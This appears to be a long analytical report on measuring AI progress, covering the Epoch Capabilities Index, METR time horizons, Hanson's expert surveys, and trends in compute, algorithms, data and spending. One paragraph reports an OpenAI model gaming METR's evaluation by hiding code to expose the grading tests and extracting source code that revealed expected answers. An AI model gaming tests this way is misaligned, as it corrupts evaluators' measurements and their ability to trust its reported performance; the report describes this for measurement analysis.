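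Their formula does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not force capability to rise over time. The capability estimates still rise, from 1.60 for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 2.65 for GPT-5 (August 2025). On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted formula accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on average. A single number per model does not capture some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted at coding, and Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on a test of identifying where photographs were taken.

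The Epoch Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of this scale, built from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because these two anchors and the zero are arbitrary, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same difference in index scores also translates into different gains on different benchmarks. For example, two benchmarks in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. When a model's index score goes from 140 to 150, its expected benchmark score rises from 39% to 59% on one and from 25% to 72% on the other.

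Epoch AI says that in theory a 10-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes this by comparing the index to IQ. The step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the test's designers fixed the spacing by assumption. The gaps between models on the index likewise depend on its S-shaped formula, and another curve could give the same ranking with different gaps. Lewis adds that researchers write benchmarks in response to what current models can and cannot do, so the tests are not an independent sample of useful work.

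In the scale's defense, it agrees with a measure built differently. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Their conversion formula gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. This agreement makes it unlikely that either series reflects a quirk of one set of tests. It does not resolve Lewis's objection, because both series could track success on neatly scored tasks and still misstate progress on other work.

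### Timing tasks by human work

METR's time horizon measures difficulty in human working time rather than abstract points. The unit is easy to understand, but the steps used to calculate a value such as "4 minutes" matter a good deal. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe these steps for METR's set of 228 software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

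METR first times software engineers as they attempt the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Failed attempts do not count, which can make a task that only the fastest engineers finish look shorter than it is. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

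AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR takes each system's successes and failures and fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The number α reflects the system's overall strength, and β is the amount by which the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task gets twice as long. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

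With α = 6 and β = 1, for example, the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The formula gives a 73% chance of success on a 32-minute task and 27% on a task of just over two hours. The system reaches 80% reliability on tasks of up to about 25 minutes. A system with α = 3 and β = 0.5 has the same 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is about 9 minutes. A single horizon therefore doesn't show how reliable a system is on shorter tasks. The calculation also ignores how long the AI takes.

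The method works only if the time humans need for a task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI systems. METR found that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds on its software tasks, and suggested that AI agents often fail because they cannot string many actions together, even when they can manage each step. But Nguyen and Fithian cite low correlations elsewhere, in METR's own test on video understanding and in a broad study of economically relevant tasks.

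### Whether equal multiples are equal progress

Charts of time horizons usually have a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling has the same height. Readers naturally see a rise from 3 to 30 minutes and a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours as equal progress, since both are tenfold. METR's curve assumes something close to this, because the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time task length doubles.

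Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on the results of 26 AI systems. They let the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI systems curve wherever the data required it, except that longer tasks could not become easier on average. The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks in METR's set were barely harder for AI systems than two-minute ones. A small gain in ability can therefore take a system from two-minute tasks to half-hour tasks, and going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

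To check that their curve was not just fitting noise, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their curve predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For any single system the advantage was usually too small to be certain, and for the strongest systems the two curves were nearly the same.

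The general rise in METR's chart remains after this correction. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the published horizons grew exponentially, and their own estimates of each system's underlying ability, once rescaled, follow those horizons almost exactly. METR's straight line cuts through the flat stretch, so its published values behave more like an ability score than a number of minutes. A reader can treat equal vertical distances on the chart as roughly equal steps in ability, or read the axis literally as human time, but not both. Lewis's objection about spacing also applies to the first reading.

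The relationship between task length and difficulty may also differ for tasks longer than those in the set. Beyond a day of human work, difficulty might again increase little with length, and time horizons would then rise sharply with little real improvement. If difficulty instead increased steeply, horizons could stall while systems kept getting better.

### The shortage of long tasks

By 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR does not trust measurements above 16 hours. Long tasks are expensive to make because someone has to be paid to do each one, several times if possible, and a program must be able to score the result.

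METR (2026) had a further problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one case it hid code in an unfinished submission to expose the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which treats cheating as failure, Sol's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts in which it cheated gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours.

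The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of between four and five doublings. METR considers none of the three robust. The interval for 71 hours is so wide because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but because the assessment relies on the trend, it cannot be independent evidence for it.

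In November 2026 METR released a new set of tests in a report whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. Models did much less well on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

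Automatically scored benchmarks leave out much of this work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the need for automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks, and that time horizons therefore greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support his claim about the level of practical ability. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the horizon is the task length at which agents succeed half the time, the practical horizon is at most a tenth of a working week. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure comes from everyday use rather than a controlled test of one model. Task length was also a poor guide to difficulty in OpenAI's data, where agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those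 in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The same figures show that progress is not limited to benchmarks. The success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March 2026 and doubled over the next seven months. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

### How much of the rise is secure

The premise that software capability rose by a measurable amount is safest as the claim that newer leading models beat older ones on a wide range of tests, which holds whatever unit is used. It is also safe to say that the rise on well-defined software tasks was large. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023. The lower end of METR's most cautious interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, three years later, is 5 hours, or 75 times as long. Part of that increase falls in the range up to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are not much harder, but the rest is still a tenfold increase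 in a range where they are.

Claims about the exact size of the rise are much weaker. A factor such as 75 applies to one kind of task and would change with the task set, the reliability required or the treatment of cheating, so it does not mean that AI in general became 75 times as capable. Comparisons of the speed of progress between distant periods are weaker still, because they assume that a point gained in 2019 equals a point gained in 2026.

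The good measures also cover only a small part of the twenty years. When METR (2026) introduced its set of 228 tasks in January, it did not retest any model from before 2023. The values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which take the series back to 2019, come from an older set. The oldest benchmark that Ho and colleagues used dates from 2016. The decade before that has only separate tests with no common scale, so the best-measured record of machine learning is between three and ten years long. Estimates of progress over the full twenty years have to come from people who worked in the field.

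## Researchers' estimates of how far AI had come in twenty years

A fractional progress estimate is an experienced researcher's judgement of what share of the distance to human-level ability a field has covered in a given period. Robin Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, began collecting these estimates in 2012. He had just returned to a conference on his old subject, the use of probability in AI.

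A few others at the conference with twenty years' experience roughly agreed with Hanson's guess of 5 to 10%. He thought progress had arguably slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance.

To get from a share to a date, Hanson assumes that the pace stays the same. If a field covers a share f of the distance in T years, then

total time = T / f

A field that covers 5% of the way to human-level AI in 20 years needs 400 years in total, leaving 380. At 10%, it needs 200 years, leaving 180. Hanson concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

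### Answers from other subfields

Over the next five years, Hanson asked the same question of researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events, and of some who came to his talks. The table lists some of their answers and when each subfield would reach human level if it kept the same pace.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Human level at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
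| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 2093 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 2196 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | 2396 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | under 1% | after 3994 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | after 5997 |

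Some answers did not fit the scale. Boi Faltings and Kautz said that constraint satisfaction programs, which search for values that meet a set of conditions, had already reached human level twenty years earlier. Peter Norvig gave no percentage but said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, while deeper question answering still had far to go.

The sample was small and informal, made up of about 15 researchers Hanson happened to meet, one of whom studied human vision rather than AI. Nobody defined "human level" for each subfield, so Cardie's 20% and Kautz's 10% for language may reflect different ideas of the goal as much as different views of progress.

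The answers about acceleration changed over the years. AI Impacts reports in its summary of the survey that only one respondent saw any acceleration, but its own table lists four. Three of those four answered in 2015 or 2016, and Hanson recorded that they placed the acceleration in the previous two to five years. In 2012, everyone whose answer he recorded said the pace was steady. A change that began three years ago would barely affect an average over twenty years, so the percentages could stay near 5% while the pace was already rising.

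### Fixing the field in advance

In 2013 Hanson added a rule that estimates should be for "a field of AI as it was conceived twenty years ago", because people looking back can always define areas in which progress was great.

Suppose researchers in 1992 list ten problems. By 2012 they have covered 5% of the distance on eight of them and 60% on the other two. The average is 16% and the median 5%. But the two successful problems have grown into large fields, and some of the other eight have nearly died out. An interviewer who looks for experts in the prominent fields of 2012 will mostly hear 60%. This is hindsight bias, because the outcome has influenced which fields the interviewer thinks of as AI. Citing the production-planning model as typical of algorithmic progress is the same mistake.

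The rule specifies the problem but allows any method. If a neural network learns to transcribe speech, that counts as progress in speech recognition even if nobody in the field expected neural networks to succeed.

It does not remove every bias, however. Researchers may leave a problem once programs solve it, so those with twenty years in one subfield may come disproportionately from subfields where progress is slow. Experts can also discover that a goal, such as human conversation, is harder than they thought, which lowers their estimate of the share of progress made towards it even though the software is as good as before. Both effects would make the estimates too low, whereas hindsight bias makes them too high.

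### From percentages to dates

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated what these answers imply about when human-level AI (HLAI) will arrive. The calculation assumes that AI keeps advancing at the average rate respondents had observed, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It could arrive earlier than that if a few subfields are enough for a system that people would call human-level, or later if such a system needs subfields that do not exist yet.

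The median for Hanson's sample was 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. An answer of 5% given in 2012 leads to exactly this number, because covering 5% of the distance in 20 years implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

AI Impacts had also asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Each respondent named the area they had worked in longest, gave the number of years, and estimated what fraction of the distance from its state at the start of that time to human-level ability the area had covered. For a person with T years in an area who answers f, the number of years remaining from 2020 is

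T / f − T − 4

where the 4 accounts for the time between 2016 and 2020. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses and left out those that put progress at 100% or more. The results depend heavily on how long people had been in their field:

| Group | Respondents | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
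| 2016 survey, under 10 years in field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |

Hanson suggested separating people by experience, since he had asked only those with at least twenty years of it. AI Impacts offers two explanations for the pattern. Most of the progress may have been recent, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

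To illustrate the first explanation, suppose that between 1996 and 2011 a field covered 2% of the distance, and that between 2011 and 2016 it covered another 8%. A researcher who joined in 1996 has seen the field cover 10% in twenty years, and extrapolating that rate from 2016 gives 180 more years. A researcher who joined in 2011 has seen it cover 8% in five years, which gives about 56 more years. Both remember correctly, and they disagree only because they average over different periods. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating, which supports this explanation.

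The same pattern would appear if people gave much the same percentage however long they had worked in their field. If everyone answered 15%, the formula would give a date 24 years after 2020 for someone with 5 years in a field and 138 years after 2020 for someone with 25. These are close to the medians of 24 and 142 for the least and most experienced groups. If respondents had only a vague sense of "some progress, with most of it still to come", the formula by itself would produce later dates for people with longer careers.

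Another result suggests that many answers were rough. Estimates from people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole imply human level in 32 years, while estimates from those who named narrower areas imply 44. The date for the whole field should be the later one, since one would expect the field to reach human level only once its parts had.

Experience also doesn't explain the whole difference between the surveys. The most experienced group's estimate in 2016 is still 230 years earlier than that of Hanson's sample, though that group had only eight people, so one or two different answers could move its median a long way. The 2016 survey also covered only machine-learning researchers, which left out areas such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. It let respondents name their area as they saw it in 2016, without Hanson's rule. One answer was "deep learning", which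 had become prominent because of its recent success. Some of the optimism in the larger survey may therefore reflect the hindsight bias that Hanson wanted to avoid.

### How much computing 372 years would bring

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, raised a different objection. Computing grew explosively during the decades in Hanson's survey, so anyone who extrapolates that period's rate of progress is also assuming that this growth will continue.

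They begin with the example of a one-dollar investment that grows by 10% a year and takes just over 241 years to become $10 billion. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, after about 217.4 years, and the rest takes only 24 more. An investor who extrapolated linearly from the first $1 billion would expect the full amount to take 2,174 years. The logarithm of wealth rises steadily, so extrapolating from that instead gives the right answer. A linear forecast is therefore accurate only if the measure of progress rises in a straight line.

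The argument about AI then goes as follows.

1. The price of a given amount of computation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and the world economy had been growing by about 3.5% a year. Together these give researchers roughly a thousand times more computing every twenty years.
2. Suppose that twenty such years cover about 5% of the distance, and that the rest requires 372 more years of the same kind.
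3. Over 372 years, the fall in price multiplies the computing that a fixed sum can buy by about 10⁴⁸. Economic growth multiplies the sum available by about 10⁵. The product is 10⁵³.
4. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. A training run at the end of the period would therefore have about 10⁷⁶.
5. This far exceeds any plausible estimate of the computation in the whole evolution of animal and human brains. It also exceeds what all the energy that has ever reached the Earth could power, given the minimum energy that physics requires for an ordinary computing step.
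6. Evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less, so human-level AI should not need this much.

Nobody could build such computers, and Xu and Shulman use the linear rule's absurd conclusion to argue that the experts' percentages should not be extended in a straight line. They expect percentages to rise slowly at first and quickly near the end. For example, they note that the human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's, yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level. Most of what people count as progress would come with the last tenfold increase.

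One reply is that computing may not be the bottleneck. If nobody knew how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computing power, the 10⁷⁶ operations would be a by-product of the long wait, not a requirement. Progress might then depend on ideas that arrive at a steady rate, and a straight-line extrapolation would be reasonable. This weakens the sixth step, because evolution shows that some process can produce intelligence with far less computation but doesn't show that researchers will find one soon.

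Hanson can make only limited use of this reply, because he has suggested that better algorithms tend to follow better hardware. Also, when he applied his survey to a future in which the economy doubles every month, he measured the remaining distance in economic doublings. At today's pace, the economy doubles about twenty times in three centuries, so if ten of those doublings remained when the fast economy began, ordinary AI research would finish in ten months. On this view, growth in resources drives progress, and calendar time matters only because it determines how much growth there will be.

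The other reply is that the objection refutes only the 372-year figure, and the larger survey never implied anything close to that. For the 142 years of its most experienced group, the same calculation gives about 10⁴³ operations, which Xu and Shulman call more arguable though still extremely high. They think even the estimates of a few decades have a milder form of this problem. Some of the recent progress respondents had seen came from rapidly rising budgets, and the largest training runs had grown tenfold annually for several years. Thirty more years at that rate would multiply them by 10³⁰, which no budget could sustain. Slower budget growth would delay human-level AI, however, whereas the objection to the 372-year figure is a reason to expect it sooner. The argument is therefore much more useful for ruling out very late dates than for choosing between 2045 and 2100.

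### Language and video since the survey

Two of the estimates for language allow a rough check of linear extrapolation. At a constant pace, Cardie's 20% by 2013 would have become 33% by 2026, and Kautz's 10% by 2016 would have become 15%. If language technology has now covered more than about a third of the distance, both extrapolations were too low.

It probably has, judging by the above-human scores in language understanding on Roser's chart and by Claude's translation of Bun. Norvig's reservation about deeper question answering is now much weaker, since the best models solve nearly all of a set of very hard math problems. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues go much further and argue that it does, which would put the covered share at or near 100%.

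That conclusion is still open to dispute. In a July 2026 review of the evidence on AI timelines, Wiblin finds that models continue to struggle with complex real-world tasks. He discusses experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These failures bear on language because much of the work is done in words, and natural language processing, broadly defined, always aimed at more than answering test questions. Someone who gives them great weight could still put language at 60 or 70%, but even that would be about double the higher of the two linear forecasts.

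Video is harder to compare. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a system that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges checked 2,247 of its sentences against the clips and rated 601 (26.7%) as true of the video, but only 178 (7.9%) as describing something salient in it. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" given how hard the problem was.

These scores show how much an estimate like "5% of the distance" depends on the choice of goal. If the field began at zero in 1992 and a perfect score is human level, the linear rule gives a total of 75 years when the goal is true sentences and about 250 when it is salient ones. Both assumptions are doubtful, and even sentences written by people about a video will not satisfy every judge. To measure progress since 2012 on this scale, judges would have to rate a current system's sentences about the same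 clips, along with some written by people.

### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson did not treat his survey as a precise timetable. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. Later, when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of about 2150 in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* He stressed that his uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure" it would not happen in the next thirty years and offered to bet on it. His median is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 that AI Impacts derived from his sample.

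He had reasons beyond the survey. Impressive demonstrations had drawn him into AI in 1983, and he had since come to see them as a recurring event. He argued that people misjudge the remaining distance because their own minds feel simple to them, with most of the complexity hidden. He also noted that far more money goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and he would start to worry about AI displacing people once that share became high.

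Payments are a useful check on benchmarks because customers pay for work that a test may not capture. But a share that starts small and grows exponentially stays low and seems to grow slowly for a long time, so payments, like the percentages, would give a clear warning only late in the process.

Hanson's more recent statements give no date for human-level AI. In *this time is always different*, he describes AIs as humanity's descendants and argues against pausing their development. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he says that he has come to fear, and maybe even expect, a longer delay before the future described in his book *The Age of Em*, which is about computer emulations of individual human brains. He had earlier thought emulations slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first, so a delay to emulations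 is little evidence of when language models might.

### The assumption behind the dates

The assumed growth curve affects the forecast far more than the experts' disagreement about past progress does. For example, a field might have come either 5% or 10% of the way to its goal by 2012, and that share might then either grow by the same amount every year or double every five years.

| Share covered by 2012 | Same amount every year | Doubling every five years |
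|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 more years | 22 more years |
| 10% | 180 more years | 17 more years |

Doubling the estimate of past progress cuts the linear forecast by about half, while assuming that total progress doubles every five years cuts it by a factor of more than ten. The five-year figure is only an illustration, since Hanson's respondents gave no doubling time, but a slower doubling has a similar effect. If progress doubled every ten years, a field at 5% would need 43 more years to reach 100%.

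The reports of steady progress in 2012 count against the faster curve. If a field's share had doubled every five years to reach 5% in 2012, it would have been about 0.3% in 1992 and 1.25% in 2002. The field would have advanced four times as far in the second decade as in the first, and we might expect experienced researchers to have noticed. But a rise from about 1% to 5% may be hard to see when 95% of the distance remains. Most of the researchers in the 2016 survey also did report acceleration.

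Roser and Hanson looked back over many of the same years. Roser extrapolated the exponential growth of training compute and cited a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Hanson assumed that ability grows by a constant amount each year and arrived at a timeline of centuries. Even a reader who accepts both accounts of the past must decide how growth in computing and other inputs translates into ability before preferring either forecast.

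## What drove the gains in machine learning

The gains in machine learning have come mainly from more computing power for training, better algorithms, better data, and more computing power when a model answers a question. Extrapolating the trend assumes that these causes will continue.

### More computing for training

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of training compute at 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. At 4.1 times a year, compute grows by a factor of about 1.3 million in ten years. Chips that followed Moore's law, doubling in performance every two years, would account for a factor of only 32. The remaining factor of 42,000 came mostly from companies spending more to buy far more chips and run them for longer, although chips designed for neural networks probably improved faster than Moore's law. Unlike better chips,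 which provide more compute for the same budget, growth in spending requires new funds every year.

The growth rate since 2024 is uncertain because companies have published little about their recent models. Total computing is a poor guide to it because companies can use their chips for training, experiments or answering customers' questions. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products and the rest for experiments. The capacity of the world's AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year.

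### The same results from less computing

Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a model needs a third of the training compute that an equally good model needed a year earlier, efficiency has tripled. Researchers multiply efficiency by training compute and call the product effective compute. A company that triples its efficiency and quadruples its training compute has twelve times as much effective compute.

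The simplest way to estimate efficiency is to pick a level of ability and note how much compute successive models needed to reach it. This can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would make training 244 million times as efficient after a year.

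Ho and colleagues used a formula instead. It relates their capability score C, which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the effect of extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, within each of three generations of its LLaMA family, gave an average estimate for k of 0.168. Among the best models from all companies, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute alone would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to raise the score by as much, so the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year.

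This result depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a yearly gain of 4x, and the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20x. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and others, estimated progress at a factor of 3 a year. An update widened the range to between 1.5 and 64. Aaron Scher's median estimate in 2025 was a factor of 16. Ho's own best guess is now a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His guess includes progress in post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text.

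Some of the agreement between estimates is accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures of 3 to 4 times a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and argues that they describe different things. One of the three is for the cost of running a model, not training it. The 2024 paper also assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could seriously distort the result, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower.

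The estimated rate of progress also depends on the level of performance chosen. In image recognition, the estimated time for required compute to halve can vary tenfold between levels, according to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. The estimates should not vary this much if efficiency grew by the same factor at every level.

### Which inventions mattered

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. The 2024 paper had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

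| Modern component | Purpose | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser, not plain gradient descent | Decides how far to adjust each parameter | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position encoding, not sinusoidal | Tells the model the order of the words | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation, not GeLU | Transforms signals within a layer | 1.17 times |
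| Newer learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of adjustments during training | under 1.05 times |

Together, the changes gave less than the product of their separate gains, contrary to the usual assumption. Undoing four changes made since 2017 reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from multiplying their separate effects, probably because the older components worked well with each other. All the changes since 2012 that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the switch to a new architecture, gave a combined gain of 7.9 at this small scale. Generous allowances for better data and other inventions they had not tested raised this to 76, about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain to be explained.

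They found a likely explanation by repeating the comparison at several sizes. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, which read a text word by word and carry forward a running summary. The Transformer, which replaced them, compares each word directly with all the words before it. For each design, they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If a Transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to keep up. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in compute. This makes it a scale-dependent improvement, meaning a better method whose advantage grows with the amount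 of compute. The later components in the table barely changed the exponent.

Another scale-dependent improvement was a better division of compute between larger models and more text. Under Kaplan scaling, a recipe that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a company with 100 times as much compute would make its model 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla recipe of 2022, it would increase both about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla's advantage over Kaplan scaling grows with scale.

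They then extrapolated to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla recipe for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360. The first two improvements, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain would be a factor of only about 20, less than the gain from Moore's law over ten years.

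The rate of progress therefore depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose a company trains one modern Transformer a year, each with about four times as much compute as the last. All of them use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each word. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about two times that of ordinary Transformers. A forecast that algorithms will keep improving by 63% a year could thus come true relative to LSTMs without any improvement on today's methods.

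The size of these gains is much less certain than their direction. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors, then extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude in compute. If the difference between the two exponents changed by 25% in either direction, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with their results at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. They also do not know how many companies ever used Kaplan scaling. But speech researchers have also found that Transformers gain more from compute than LSTMs do, so the pattern is probably not just an artifact of one set of small experiments.

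### Better data and longer answers

Gundlach and colleagues did not test data, which may be an even larger source of progress. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If training became 10 times more efficient each year, it should have become about a million times more efficient between the two models, but their designs are fairly similar. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the gains that people credit to algorithms. Companies used to train on web pages with little filtering. They now select text carefully, generate more of it with other models, and aim it at the tasks they want a model to do well.

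In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the gains from better models with the gains from better data. For models, they compared GPT-2's methods with those of OLMo-2, which include newer optimisers and position encodings. For data, they compared a 2019 collection of web pages popular on Reddit with a much larger 2025 collection selected by a trained filter. Data contributed more, but they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

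Some of these gains can last longer than others. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, because little is left to remove from a well-filtered collection. Companies can more easily keep producing data for post-training, such as tasks that a program can score, and AI systems may help write them.

Another method, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but a company at the frontier still has to train the larger model.

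Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved models as much as using ten times the compute in initial training would have. But the reasoning takes extra compute for every answer, and each further gain of the same size tends to need several times as much reasoning. The newsletter SemiAnalysis claims in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came entirely from post-training.

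Ho likewise observed in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is good evidence that progress can continue when one cause weakens, because others can take over. It also means that some causes of the recent progress are only a few years old, and a long record of growth in compute is little help in predicting how long they will last.

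### How long spending can grow

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a 77% increase, according to *Tom's Hardware*, which cited figures compiled by the *Financial Times*. At that growth rate, their annual spending would reach about $2.3 trillion in 2028, which is enormous but perhaps not impossible. It would reach about $12.6 trillion in 2031.

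The world economy produces somewhat more than $110 trillion a year, so four companies would be investing about a tenth of today's world output. Four years later, they would be investing more than all of it. Faster economic growth would delay this slightly, but spending cannot keep growing by 77% a year until the mid-2030s.

Training compute could keep growing rapidly for somewhat longer than spending. Companies could use more of their chips for training, and even a flat budget increases the total number of chips until old ones wear out as fast as new ones are added. But both sources of growth are temporary. Roser cites an estimate that compute growth will return to its older, slower rate in the early 2030s, which fits this reasoning well.

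Other limits could take effect earlier. Cunningham and colleagues mention electricity and local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, which is small compared with the four companies' investments.

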